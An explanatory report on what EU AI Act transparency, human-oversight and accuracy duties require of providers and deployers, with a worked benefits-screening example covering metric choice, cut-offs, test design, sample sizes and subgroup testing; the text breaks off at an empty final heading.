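# What transparency and human-oversight duties require in practice for checking AI model accuracy

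## What do the laws require, and of whom?

Transparency and human-oversight duties are legal obligations on the organisations that make and use AI systems. Transparency duties require the maker to tell the user what a system is for, how well it performs and where it tends to fail. Human-oversight duties require that a person can follow what the system does and overrule it. Both matter for accuracy because a user is unlikely to catch a system's mistakes without knowing roughly how many to expect and having somebody in place to look for them. The main example is the EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

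The Act bans nine practices outright, puts light obligations or none on most other AI systems, and keeps its full set of requirements for *high-risk systems*. There are two ways into that class. One is through the system's use. Annex III of the Act names eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, gives software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers as examples. The other way in is through a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device with an AI safety component. (Not every system in the eight areas counts. A provider can document that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task,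 and so stay outside.)

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A *provider*, as defined in a margin note to *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer can become a provider, for example by changing an ordinary system into a high-risk one, according to *Obligations on deployers* by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

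An invented case, "the benefits example", illustrates the roles. A software company sells a benefits office a system that screens 10,000 benefit applications a month, of which 200 are ineligible. The system flags 180 of those 200, but also wrongly flags 490 eligible applications. The company is the provider, the benefits office is the deployer, and the caseworkers who open the 670 flagged files are the overseers. The system is high-risk because access to essential public services is one of the eight areas.

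### What the provider owes

Three of the four articles that matter most here set requirements for the system itself: Article 13 on transparency, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 15 on accuracy. Most of their sentences have "high-risk AI systems" as the subject and don't name a responsible organisation. Article 16(a), which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints, requires providers to ensure that their systems comply.

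*Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. It gives no figure, and what is "appropriate" for a given task is hard to decide. The third paragraph sets a firmer duty by requiring the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the *instructions for use* that come with the system. Article 15 also requires providers to design against biased outputs returning as inputs in systems that keep learning after release. For example, if the benefits office's mistaken rejections became next year's training data, the system would learn to treat its own errors as correct.

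The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* lists what else goes into the instructions. For accuracy, they must give the level against which the provider tested and validated the system, the level that "can be expected", and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A test score alone is therefore not enough. The benefits office should also learn what accuracy to expect on its own applications and, for example, that scanned handwritten forms make the results worse. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. They must cover performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", which leaves the provider some discretion.

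Article 13's transparency duty covers information that one organisation gives another, so benefit applicants get nothing from it. Under Article 26, the deployer must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. Article 86 also gives them a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the system's output seriously harms them, as a wrongly refused benefit could.

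Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way the provider works out the plan before the system goes on sale, and the measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* then lists five things that the design must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

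1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something like it.

Article 14 requires these abilities but does not specify how often anyone must use them or what share of errors reviewers must catch. On its face, the article allows a provider to meet the fourth item by putting a working override on the screen, even if the caseworkers never use it. The article's only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on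 it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum uses.

### What the deployer owes, and how the duties join up

The fourth article sets out the deployer's duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the benefits office must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them support. It must also monitor the system's operation. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. As a public authority, it must also check that the system is registered in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and must not use it if it is not. The office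 may decide how to organise its staff to meet these duties.

The four articles form a loop. The provider tests the system and declares, for example, that it finds 180 of every 200 ineligible applications and that 490 of every 670 flags are wrong. A caseworker who knows the second figure treats a flag as a reason to open the file, not as a verdict. The office can monitor the system against the declared figures. If wrong flags rise from 490 a month to 900 after the application form changes, the office can recognize the rise as a fault and report it to the provider, which must also monitor its systems after sale.

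If the office has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products already on sale). It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's internal governance rules.

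The later duties do little to make up for an uninformative accuracy declaration, because even competent overseers and diligent monitoring staff start from the instructions for use. If a provider declared only the overall share of correct outputs, the caseworkers would not know that most flags are wrong, and the office could monitor that share for months without noticing much.

### How a broad requirement becomes something to check

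The word "appropriate" is too vague for an engineer to test a system against. According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), an analysis of technical standards under the Act, the drafters deliberately kept its high-risk requirements abstract and relied on standards to make them more prescriptive. This is the EU's usual method for product safety, known as the New Legislative Framework. The law states the essential requirements, and experts from industry and elsewhere write voluntary technical standards that specify them in detail.

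A *harmonised standard* is a standard that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, human oversight, and transparency towards users. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards. Once a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

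That reference gives the standard its legal value. A provider that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that its system meets the requirements unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may meet the requirements some other way, but then it has to prove that it has done so. *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits the presumption to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard on accuracy covered how to choose and report metrics but not how good the results must be, a provider that followed it would have no presumption that its results were good enough.

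The presumption also helps providers far more than deployers. Article 40 ties it to the requirements on the system, which include Articles 13 to 15, but deployers' duties under Article 26 are in a different section of the Act. At least for now, a benefits office that wants to know whether its caseworkers are competent enough therefore has no standard it could follow to get the same protection.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the requirements. For most stand-alone systems, no outside inspector is involved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes in its recitals that among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently fall within the remit of outside assessment bodies. The company in the benefits example assesses its own system, as would the maker of a hiring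 or credit tool, so the first outsider to question the declared accuracy figure may well be a customer. AI in regulated products follows the procedure set by the product's own safety law, with the AI requirements added, and that procedure can involve an outside body.

### When the duties start

None of the duties in Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 applies yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those in the Annex III areas, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Once the duties apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

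According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the delay happened because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were all late. Most of the standards are still missing. In *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note last updated on 21 October 2026, Tristan Marcelin counts one harmonised standard published so far, on quality management, with the rest in development.

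The Omnibus left the wording of the four articles unchanged but softened another, Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet Article 26's more specific requirement for competent and trained overseers. A general awareness course may therefore satisfy Article 4 but would be weak evidence of compliance with Article 26.

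Some products may face lighter duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law already protects people at least as well, and it can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to those products. Under the Omnibus, most of the high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

The Act's high-risk rules have an exception for systems already on the market, and it could be large. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the rules unless the design changes significantly. The amended Article 111 sets no threshold for a "significant" change, which will matter a lot for software that its makers retrain every few months.

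When an older system is intended for use by public authorities, both its provider and its deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The law firm Cooley presents 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities, but that reading looks too generous because the date appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market. The benefits office may have until 2030 for a system it has been running since 2026, but if it first puts a newly launched system into service in January 2028, the duties apply at once.

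The European Commission also does not appear to have published guidelines on the requirements by early December 2026. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, help a company work out whether its system is high-risk, but do not explain what a high-risk system must do. In its draft text on general principles, the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. The amended Act obliges the Commission to write them, but sets no deadline for Articles 13 to 15 and 26. These guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

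### Other laws with similar duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and gives people a right to human intervention. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer of Université Grenoble Alpes recommends this rule as a model for AI oversight. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, instructed federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and have trained people oversee it. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but in 2025 postponed its start to 30 June 2026, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on it.

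## What counts as accurate enough?

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but under the European Commission's text of *Recital 74*, the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found it uncertain whether anyone is developing them. For now, the provider must decide what level is appropriate and be ready to justify that decision.

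"Accuracy" has a wider meaning in the AI Act than in statistics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, defines it as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of outputs that are correct (raw accuracy, from here on), which is only one possible metric. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reaches the same interpretation from the Act's own definition of "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

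A definition this broad can cover more than right and wrong answers. Daniel Schnurr's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of speed, which would count towards accuracy in a connected car, where a slow answer is dangerous, but not in a system where slowness harms nobody. Schnurr advises choosing the criteria that bear on the system's risks. For a system that screens benefit applications, those are mostly its false positives and false negatives.

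### The benefits example as a table

The table sets what the system did in a month against what was true of the applications.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Eligible | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The 20 are misses (false negatives, in statistics) and the 490 are false alarms (false positives). Three common metrics follow from the table:

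- Raw accuracy is (180 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 94.9%.
- Recall, the share of ineligible applications that the system finds, is 180 / 200 = 90%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 180 / 670, or about 27%.

A provider could truthfully print any of the three in a brochure, but each would give readers a quite different idea of the product.

Now suppose the office replaces the system with one that flags nobody. The replacement gets all 9,800 eligible applications right and all 200 ineligible ones wrong. Its raw accuracy is 98%, about three points higher than the working system's, but its recall is zero. Raw accuracy can be high even when a system misses every ineligible application, because such applications are rare.

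Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, which they use as their case throughout. They begin with an app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy". So few people have melanoma that a program answering "no melanoma" to every photo could score about as well. (The news headline in their reference list says 99.8% "in ruling out cancer", which may be a narrower claim: when the app calls a mole harmless, it is nearly always right. That doesn't rescue the figure. If 2 moles in 1,000 were malignant, the program that always answers no would be right 99.8% of the time on that measure too.)

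### Selecting metrics

According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, whether a system is accurate enough depends on four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what threshold to require. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a value judgement that takes effect through a technical setting. Developers make such a judgement even when they keep a software default.

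The Act requires providers to record some of this in the technical documentation, which they use to show that their system meets the requirements. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what goes in it. The documentation is separate from the instructions for use and can go into more detail.

Choosing a metric means deciding which mistakes to count. Raw accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which is hard to defend for a melanoma detector because a false alarm brings a patient an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a miss can leave a cancer untreated. Of these two mistakes, precision counts only false alarms and recall only misses.

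Some metrics correct for rarity. Balanced accuracy, for instance, averages the success rates on the two kinds of case. The benefits system gets 90% of the ineligible applications right and 95% of the eligible ones, so its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, while the system that flags nobody gets 50%. That ranking is much more sensible, but it also contains a value judgement. One miss is 1/200 of the ineligible group, and 49 false alarms are the same fraction of the 9,800 eligible applications, so balanced accuracy treats one miss as being as bad as 49 false alarms. That ratio comes purely from the group sizes, and it's unlikely that anyone at the benefits office would have chosen it.

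A developer can instead choose the number deliberately and multiply the penalty for one kind of error by it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this is ethically controversial in medicine, because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of the health system. The objection is serious, but it also applies to a developer who doesn't choose a number, because the metric then implies one, as the 49 shows.

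Annex IV requires the provider to list its accuracy metrics and explain why they suit the specific system. The provider of the benefits system would have to explain, for example, why it reports recall and precision rather than raw accuracy. The Annex doesn't specify the explanation's form or how thorough it must be, so one sentence might be enough. Some choices of metric are plainly wrong, though. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find gaps in compliance with the Act, counts a metric that doesn't suit the type of system as a gap. Its example is a generative system scored by root-mean-square error, which measures how far numerical predictions fall from the true values.

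### Balancing metrics against each other

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. A melanoma detector that refers more patients to a dermatologist will catch more melanomas but also refer more healthy people. Developers often combine the two figures into one, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For the benefits system, the F1 score is 0.41.

A combined score can hide the differences an office needs to see to choose between systems. A second, much more cautious system might find only 60 of the 200 ineligible applications but raise just 30 false alarms. Its recall would be 30% and its precision 67%, and its F1 score would also be 0.41. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the cautious system is far better, with 170 mistakes against 510. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the original system is better, with a weighted total of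 690 (20 misses at 10 each, plus 490 false alarms) against 1,430.

One version of the F-score has a setting, β, that shifts the emphasis towards recall or precision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are wary of it because the emphasis doesn't change in proportion to β. At β = 2, which people usually describe as making recall twice as important as precision, the formula counts one miss as heavily as four false alarms. Even a developer who knows exactly what priority to give recall will find it awkward to express as a value of β, and an auditor will find it even harder to work out that priority from the score. A weighted sum is easier to interpret, at least when it combines only a few metrics.

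Reporting each metric separately is even clearer, but the provider still has to judge how much recall and how much precision to require.

Under Annex IV, the provider must describe what it optimised the system for, the reasons for its main design choices, and any trade-offs in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements. The Annex also requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people, but it has no matching rule that different metrics be reported separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning may apply to both. On the wording alone, a provider could probably report a single combined score if it justified the choice.

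### Where to put the cut-off

Many screening systems produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the system flags a case. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. If the people choosing the cut-off can say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, they can use a simple rule to set it.

Call the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and suppose that an application has probability p of being ineligible. If the system flags it, there is a 1 − p chance of a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the system lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

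p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any application whose chance of being ineligible is above a cut-off of 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9.1%. If 100 applications each have a 10% chance of being ineligible, flagging them all produces about 90 false alarms. Letting them all through produces about 10 misses, which are as bad as 100 false alarms, so the system should flag them. If the chance is 8%, flagging them all produces about 92 false alarms, while the 8 or so misses from letting them through are only as bad as 80, so the system should let them through.

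This makes the 27% precision of the benefits system look less dismal. If the office really does think that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, a file is worth opening whenever the chance of ineligibility is above 9.1%, and the flagged files average three times that. (The average could still hide a good many flags that fall below 9.1%.)

The rule also works in reverse, so anyone checking a system from outside can use its cut-off to calculate how the provider has weighed the two mistakes. A cut-off of 50%, a common default, is right only if the mistakes are equally serious, and a cut-off of 20% implies that a miss is four times as serious as a false alarm. The cut-off implies a weighting even if the provider has never discussed one, and an auditor can ask whether the provider intended it.

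People will disagree about how bad each kind of error is. A miss in the benefits example costs public money. A false alarm may delay a payment to somebody who is entitled to it and needs it for rent. A finance ministry might well accept the ten-to-one ratio, while a claimants' organisation might want a false alarm to count as ten times as bad as a miss. That would move the cut-off from 9% to 91%, and the system would flag far fewer people.

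The rule works only under three conditions. The probabilities must be reliable, so that about one in ten applications scored at 10% is ineligible. The costs must be roughly the same from case to case, which is doubtful when one claim is worth fifty euros and another several thousand. The office must also have enough staff to check the flagged applications. If its caseworkers can open only 400 files a month, the cut-off has to rise until the system flags about 400, and the number of ineligible applications that get through then depends on the size of the team.

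### Measuring the metrics

A metric describes only the cases it was measured on, so it is a poor guide to how a system performs for people whom the test data barely include. How to build a test set and how large to make it are technical questions, but they also involve a value judgement about whom to include, as melanoma shows.

Melanoma can look different in different populations, so developers try to keep the proportions of men and women, for example, or of healthy and diseased skin, the same in the test data as in the whole dataset. This is called stratified sampling. Doing it for several characteristics at once requires either a very large dataset or some compromise. A developer who gets the proportions right for sex and ethnicity separately can still get them wrong for Black women, and might then overlook poor performance in that group.

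Less obvious characteristics, such as which device took the image, can matter as much. When one patient supplies several images, the developer also has to decide whether to keep them together. Doing so gives a better idea of how the system will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the characteristics of individual images.

The mix of cases in a test can change a system's measured precision, the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, even when the system stays the same. The benefits system catches 90% of ineligible applications and wrongly flags 5% of eligible ones. If the provider tested it on a set in which half the applications were ineligible, its precision would be about 95%. In the office, where 2% of applications are ineligible, its precision is about 27%.

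Annex IV deals with this choice in the most detail. The provider must describe its testing procedures and the main characteristics of its test data, and keep test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. It must also give the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to disclose more, including how they stratified the data and estimated the uncertainty of their results.

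### Setting the acceptance threshold

The last choice is how good the results must be before the provider may release the system. This acceptance threshold applies to the whole system, unlike the cut-off, which applies to each case. Setting it means deciding how much harm from mistakes is tolerable, which is the most obvious value judgement in the four choices.

How accurate an AI system needs to be depends on its role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a dermatologist only if a general practitioner finds a suspicious mole. An AI system that replaced the yearly examinations would have to do better than the dermatologists. One that only helped general practitioners decide whom to refer could be acceptable with a lower score. There are also arguments for holding a machine to a higher standard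 than the people it replaces, for instance that patients may find its decisions harder to contest.

The Act requires thresholds but doesn't specify the numbers. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Setting the threshold beforehand makes it possible to fail the test, since a provider that looks at the results first can always choose a threshold that they meet. Article 9 doesn't define "probabilistic", but it could plausibly mean that the threshold should allow for chance, as in "at least 85% recall, with 95% confidence".

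The same article requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable but doesn't specify who makes that judgment. Providers of most stand-alone systems carry out their own conformity assessments, so they both set the threshold and decide whether the system has passed. Annex IV has no separate entry for the threshold or the reasons behind it. Both should appear in the detailed description of risk management that the Annex requires, but a provider might get away with describing its procedures at length and its thresholds only briefly.

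Technical standards probably won't set numerical thresholds for accuracy. In its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants standards to require providers to show that their own choices are appropriate. The forthcoming accuracy standard, part 4 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to state what recall a benefits office should expect.

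### Human performance as the floor

Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, proposes a general lower bound for accuracy. He argues that because the Act refers to the state of the art, a provider should compare its system with the usual way of doing the same task. Often people do the task, in which case the lower bound is average human accuracy. If an established system without AI already does it better than people, the lower bound is that system's accuracy.

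Schnurr includes other AI systems in the comparison once they are part of the state of the art. He argues that one exceptionally good new product shouldn't immediately make all its competitors unlawful, so the higher accuracy must have been established for a reasonable period and the gap must be large enough to matter. The Commission's standardisation request supports this, since it describes the state of the art as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. The request doesn't mention human performance, however, so that part of the benchmark is Schnurr's own inference.

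Schnurr allows two exceptions to the rule. A system that falls below the bound could still be lawful if its provider proved that its benefits to society were important enough to outweigh the risks. And where nobody can measure accuracy by accepted criteria, or where the task is new and has no state of the art, authorities would have to decide case by case whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users.

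The proposal has no legal force. Schnurr suggests that meeting the bound could bring a presumption of conformity, but under the Act that would have to come through a harmonised standard or the Commission's substitute for one. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. CERRE lists Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are subject to the Act, among the members that gave the project support or input, alongside the Belgian and Greek telecoms regulators. It says that these members bear no responsibility for the contents. A floor at the human average is easier for such companies to meet than one at the level of the best human, though the exception puts the burden of proof on them.

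The idea is an attractive starting point. It replaces "appropriate" with a comparison people can understand, and a provider whose system did a task worse than humans would have to justify automating it. Schnurr also considers whether AI should have to beat humans by a margin to make up for its added risks, such as opacity. He decides against it, partly because such different risks and benefits don't simply cancel out.

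The numbers needed for this benchmark can be hard to get. The benefits office knows how many applications its caseworkers rejected before it bought the system. It probably doesn't know how many ineligible ones they approved, because a wrongly approved file looks like a rightly approved one. To find out, the office would have to pay experienced staff to re-examine a sample of old approvals. Many organisations will never have done this, and a provider selling to fifty of them would need an average across them all.

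It is also unclear which human process to compare the system with. Suppose that caseworkers previously had time to examine 670 randomly chosen files a month. With 2% of applications ineligible, they would have found about 13. With the system, they find 180 by reading the same number of files. A caseworker who studied all 10,000 files might do better than the system, but no office would pay for that. "Average human accuracy" could refer to either process, and the system easily beats the first but may fall short of the second.

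Even with good data, people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Suppose careful caseworkers find 160 of the 200 ineligible applications and raise 200 false alarms. The system has better recall than they do but worse precision. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the caseworkers do better, with a weighted error total of 600 against the system's 690. If it counts fifteen times as much, the system does better, with 790 against 800. A provider using the human benchmark still has to decide how much each kind of error counts, and it could choose the ratio that lets its product pass. *ComplianceAtlas* treats a purely relative claim such as "better than baseline" as a compliance gap, because such a claim gives no absolute threshold. A provider using Schnurr's benchmark would be wise to turn the human result into fixed figures for recall and precision before testing.

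A system can also match the caseworkers' average error rate while making more errors for some groups. Suppose the caseworkers and the system each wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 eligible applicants (5%), and the caseworkers' errors are spread evenly across applicants. Of the eligible applicants, 980 applied through an interpreter. The system wrongly flags 245 of those (25%) and 245 of the other 8,820 (under 3%). People who needed an interpreter are then five times as likely to face a wrongful check from the system as from the caseworkers.

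Schnurr says that standards might require separate results for relevant subgroups, and under Annex IV those figures would go in the provider's file. But his lower bound is an overall average, and this system would meet it. To prevent that, a standard would have to require comparing the system with human caseworkers separately for each group, so the office would need to know how its caseworkers treated each group in the past.

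## How is an accuracy figure tested?

A declared recall of 90% is an estimate. How far a buyer can trust it depends on which cases the provider tested, how many there were and who decided the right answers. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises on this in a non-binding accuracy guide that grew out of a trial programme with companies. AESIA plans to revise the guide as European standards appear. One of the guide's two worked examples is a system that reads complaints and estimates how likely each one is to be false. Like the system in the benefits example, it looks for bad files among many and can put an honest person under suspicion.

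### Keeping the test data separate

Developers usually divide past cases with known answers into three sets. The system learns from the training set. Developers compare versions and adjust settings on the validation set, then measure the finished system's accuracy on the test set. AESIA wants the sets to share no cases, and tells providers not to use any information from the test set when they adjust settings.

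Providers may be tempted to ignore the rule about settings, and the damage is hard to see afterwards. Suppose a provider tests 20 versions of the benefits system on the same 139 ineligible applications, and every version has a true recall of 90%. Chance alone typically moves a measured recall by about 2.5 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 95%, and a provider that picks it and declares that score will overstate its true recall by about 5 points.

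When cases are scarce, a provider can use nested cross-validation, which AESIA also suggests. The developers split the data into, say, five parts, do all the tuning on four and test the tuned model on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been used once for testing.

AESIA's example is weaker on keeping the sets apart. The developers calculate a hash, a short code derived from the text, for each complaint and check that no code appears in two sets. This catches identical texts but misses near-copies, because changing a single comma produces a completely different code. It also misses two complaints by the same person. The benefits office would have the same problem with households that reapply every year. A system that had memorised a household's details would do well on that household's next application and worse on applications from new households.

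A safer method is to assign people to the sets, not documents, so that all of one person's records stay together. Somebody has to arrange this early. In AESIA's example, the developers receive the complaints only after anonymisation, so they couldn't tell which ones belong together unless somebody had first replaced each name with a random code. (Under the GDPR, data that somebody can trace back to a person through such a code still count as personal data.)

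The example also takes an equal share of complaints from each part of Spain, "to avoid population size biases". This works well for comparing regions but poorly for calculating an overall figure. Suppose one region produces 90% of complaints and the system gets 95% of them right, while another produces 10% and the system gets 75% right. A test with equal shares would give an accuracy of 85%, but the system would get 93% right in use. AESIA says elsewhere in the guide that test data must represent the system's intended purpose, so a provider that samples equally should weight each region by its real share of complaints before declaring an overall figure.

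### Baselines and comparisons

AESIA recommends comparing a system with a trivial baseline, such as a program that always gives the most common answer, and with other baselines too. In the benefits example, the trivial baseline is the system that flags nobody. A more demanding baseline would be a simple rule, such as flagging everybody whose stated income differs from the tax record. If that rule found 170 of the 200 ineligible applications with no more false alarms than the AI system, the AI system's contribution would be the 10 extra cases it finds each month. AESIA also suggests removing a system's components one at a time to see whether accuracy falls, which shows whether the complicated parts are worth having.

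Small differences between two versions may be due to chance. AESIA names seven statistical tests for checking this but gives little help in choosing among them. For two versions tested on the same cases, McNemar's test is a natural choice because it uses only the cases where they disagree. Suppose version A catches 125 of 139 ineligible applications and version B catches 118, with A catching 10 that B misses and B catching 3 that A misses. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 3 would still happen about 9% of the time, so A's lead of five percentage points is weak evidence at best that it is better.

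For test design, AESIA refers providers to TS 4213, a technical specification for measuring classifiers, published by the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2022). A draft replacement, which ISO/IEC (2026) registered in May, also covers systems that predict a number, group similar items or make recommendations, according to ISO. Neither document is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following either brings no presumption of conformity.

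### How many cases are enough?

AESIA asks providers to report the uncertainty of their results but gives no advice on how many cases to test. For a share such as recall, the usual formula is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the share that the provider expects to find, and d is the margin of error it will accept on either side. The confidence level determines z, which is 1.96 for 95%. To confirm a recall of 90% to within 5 points at 95% confidence, the provider needs

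n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3,

which rounds up to 139 cases. "95% confidence" means that if the provider repeated the test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true recall.

All 139 cases must be ineligible applications, because recall is measured only on those. Since only 2% of applications are ineligible, the provider needs about 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 randomly drawn ones, and somebody has to work out the right answer for each. A sample of that size contains 139 ineligible applications only on average, so the provider should draw about 8,000 to be 95% sure of getting at least that many. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number of ineligible cases needed, to 554.

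A provider that has to pass a threshold may need more cases than the formula gives. Suppose it has committed to showing recall of at least 85% with 95% confidence. With 139 cases, its system has to catch about 126, or 91%. A system whose true recall is 90% would do that slightly less than half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the provider needs about 283 ineligible applications, which would take a random sample of some 14,000 applications to find. This calculation, called a power analysis, is worth doing before labelling starts.

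The formula treats the test cases as a random sample from a larger population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two figures that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions like them. Their report for the US standards institute NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, uses results from 22 language models on three common tests. According to the report, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error because a different set of questions might have given a different result.

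A benefits office needs the generalized figure because its future applications are not in the provider's test set. Article 13 of the AI Act also requires the provider to state the accuracy that a deployer can expect. If the provider tested 10,000 random applications and got the results in the benefits example, it could declare a recall of 90%, give or take 4 points, and a precision of 27%, give or take 3 points.

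### Testing each group

To measure recall equally well in five groups, the provider needs 5 × 139 = 695 ineligible applications. Finding that many by random sampling takes 34,750 applications if the groups are the same size, which they rarely are. If one applicant in ten uses an interpreter, the provider must draw 69,500 applications, almost seven months of the office's intake, to get 139 ineligible ones from applicants who use interpreters.

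The original sample of 6,950 would contain only about 14 positive cases. The formula gives a margin of 16 points, so the range for a recall of 90% would run from 74% to an impossible 106%. The formula is an approximation and is unreliable with so few cases. Other methods, such as Wilson's interval, keep the range below 100% but can't make it much narrower.

Testing five groups also makes a misleading result more likely. If the groups' results are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five ranges misses the true value. The Bonferroni correction, which AESIA names but does not explain, reduces this risk by raising the confidence level for each group from 95% to 99%. This increases the number of ineligible applications needed per group from 139 to 239.

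In AESIA's example, the developers decide that accuracy must not depend on a complainant's address or on whether they belong to a minority. This aim is sensible, but developers can easily claim to have met it if they don't specify the number of cases per group. A test with 14 cases from a minority will usually find no significant difference, even if one exists.

### Collecting more of the rare cases

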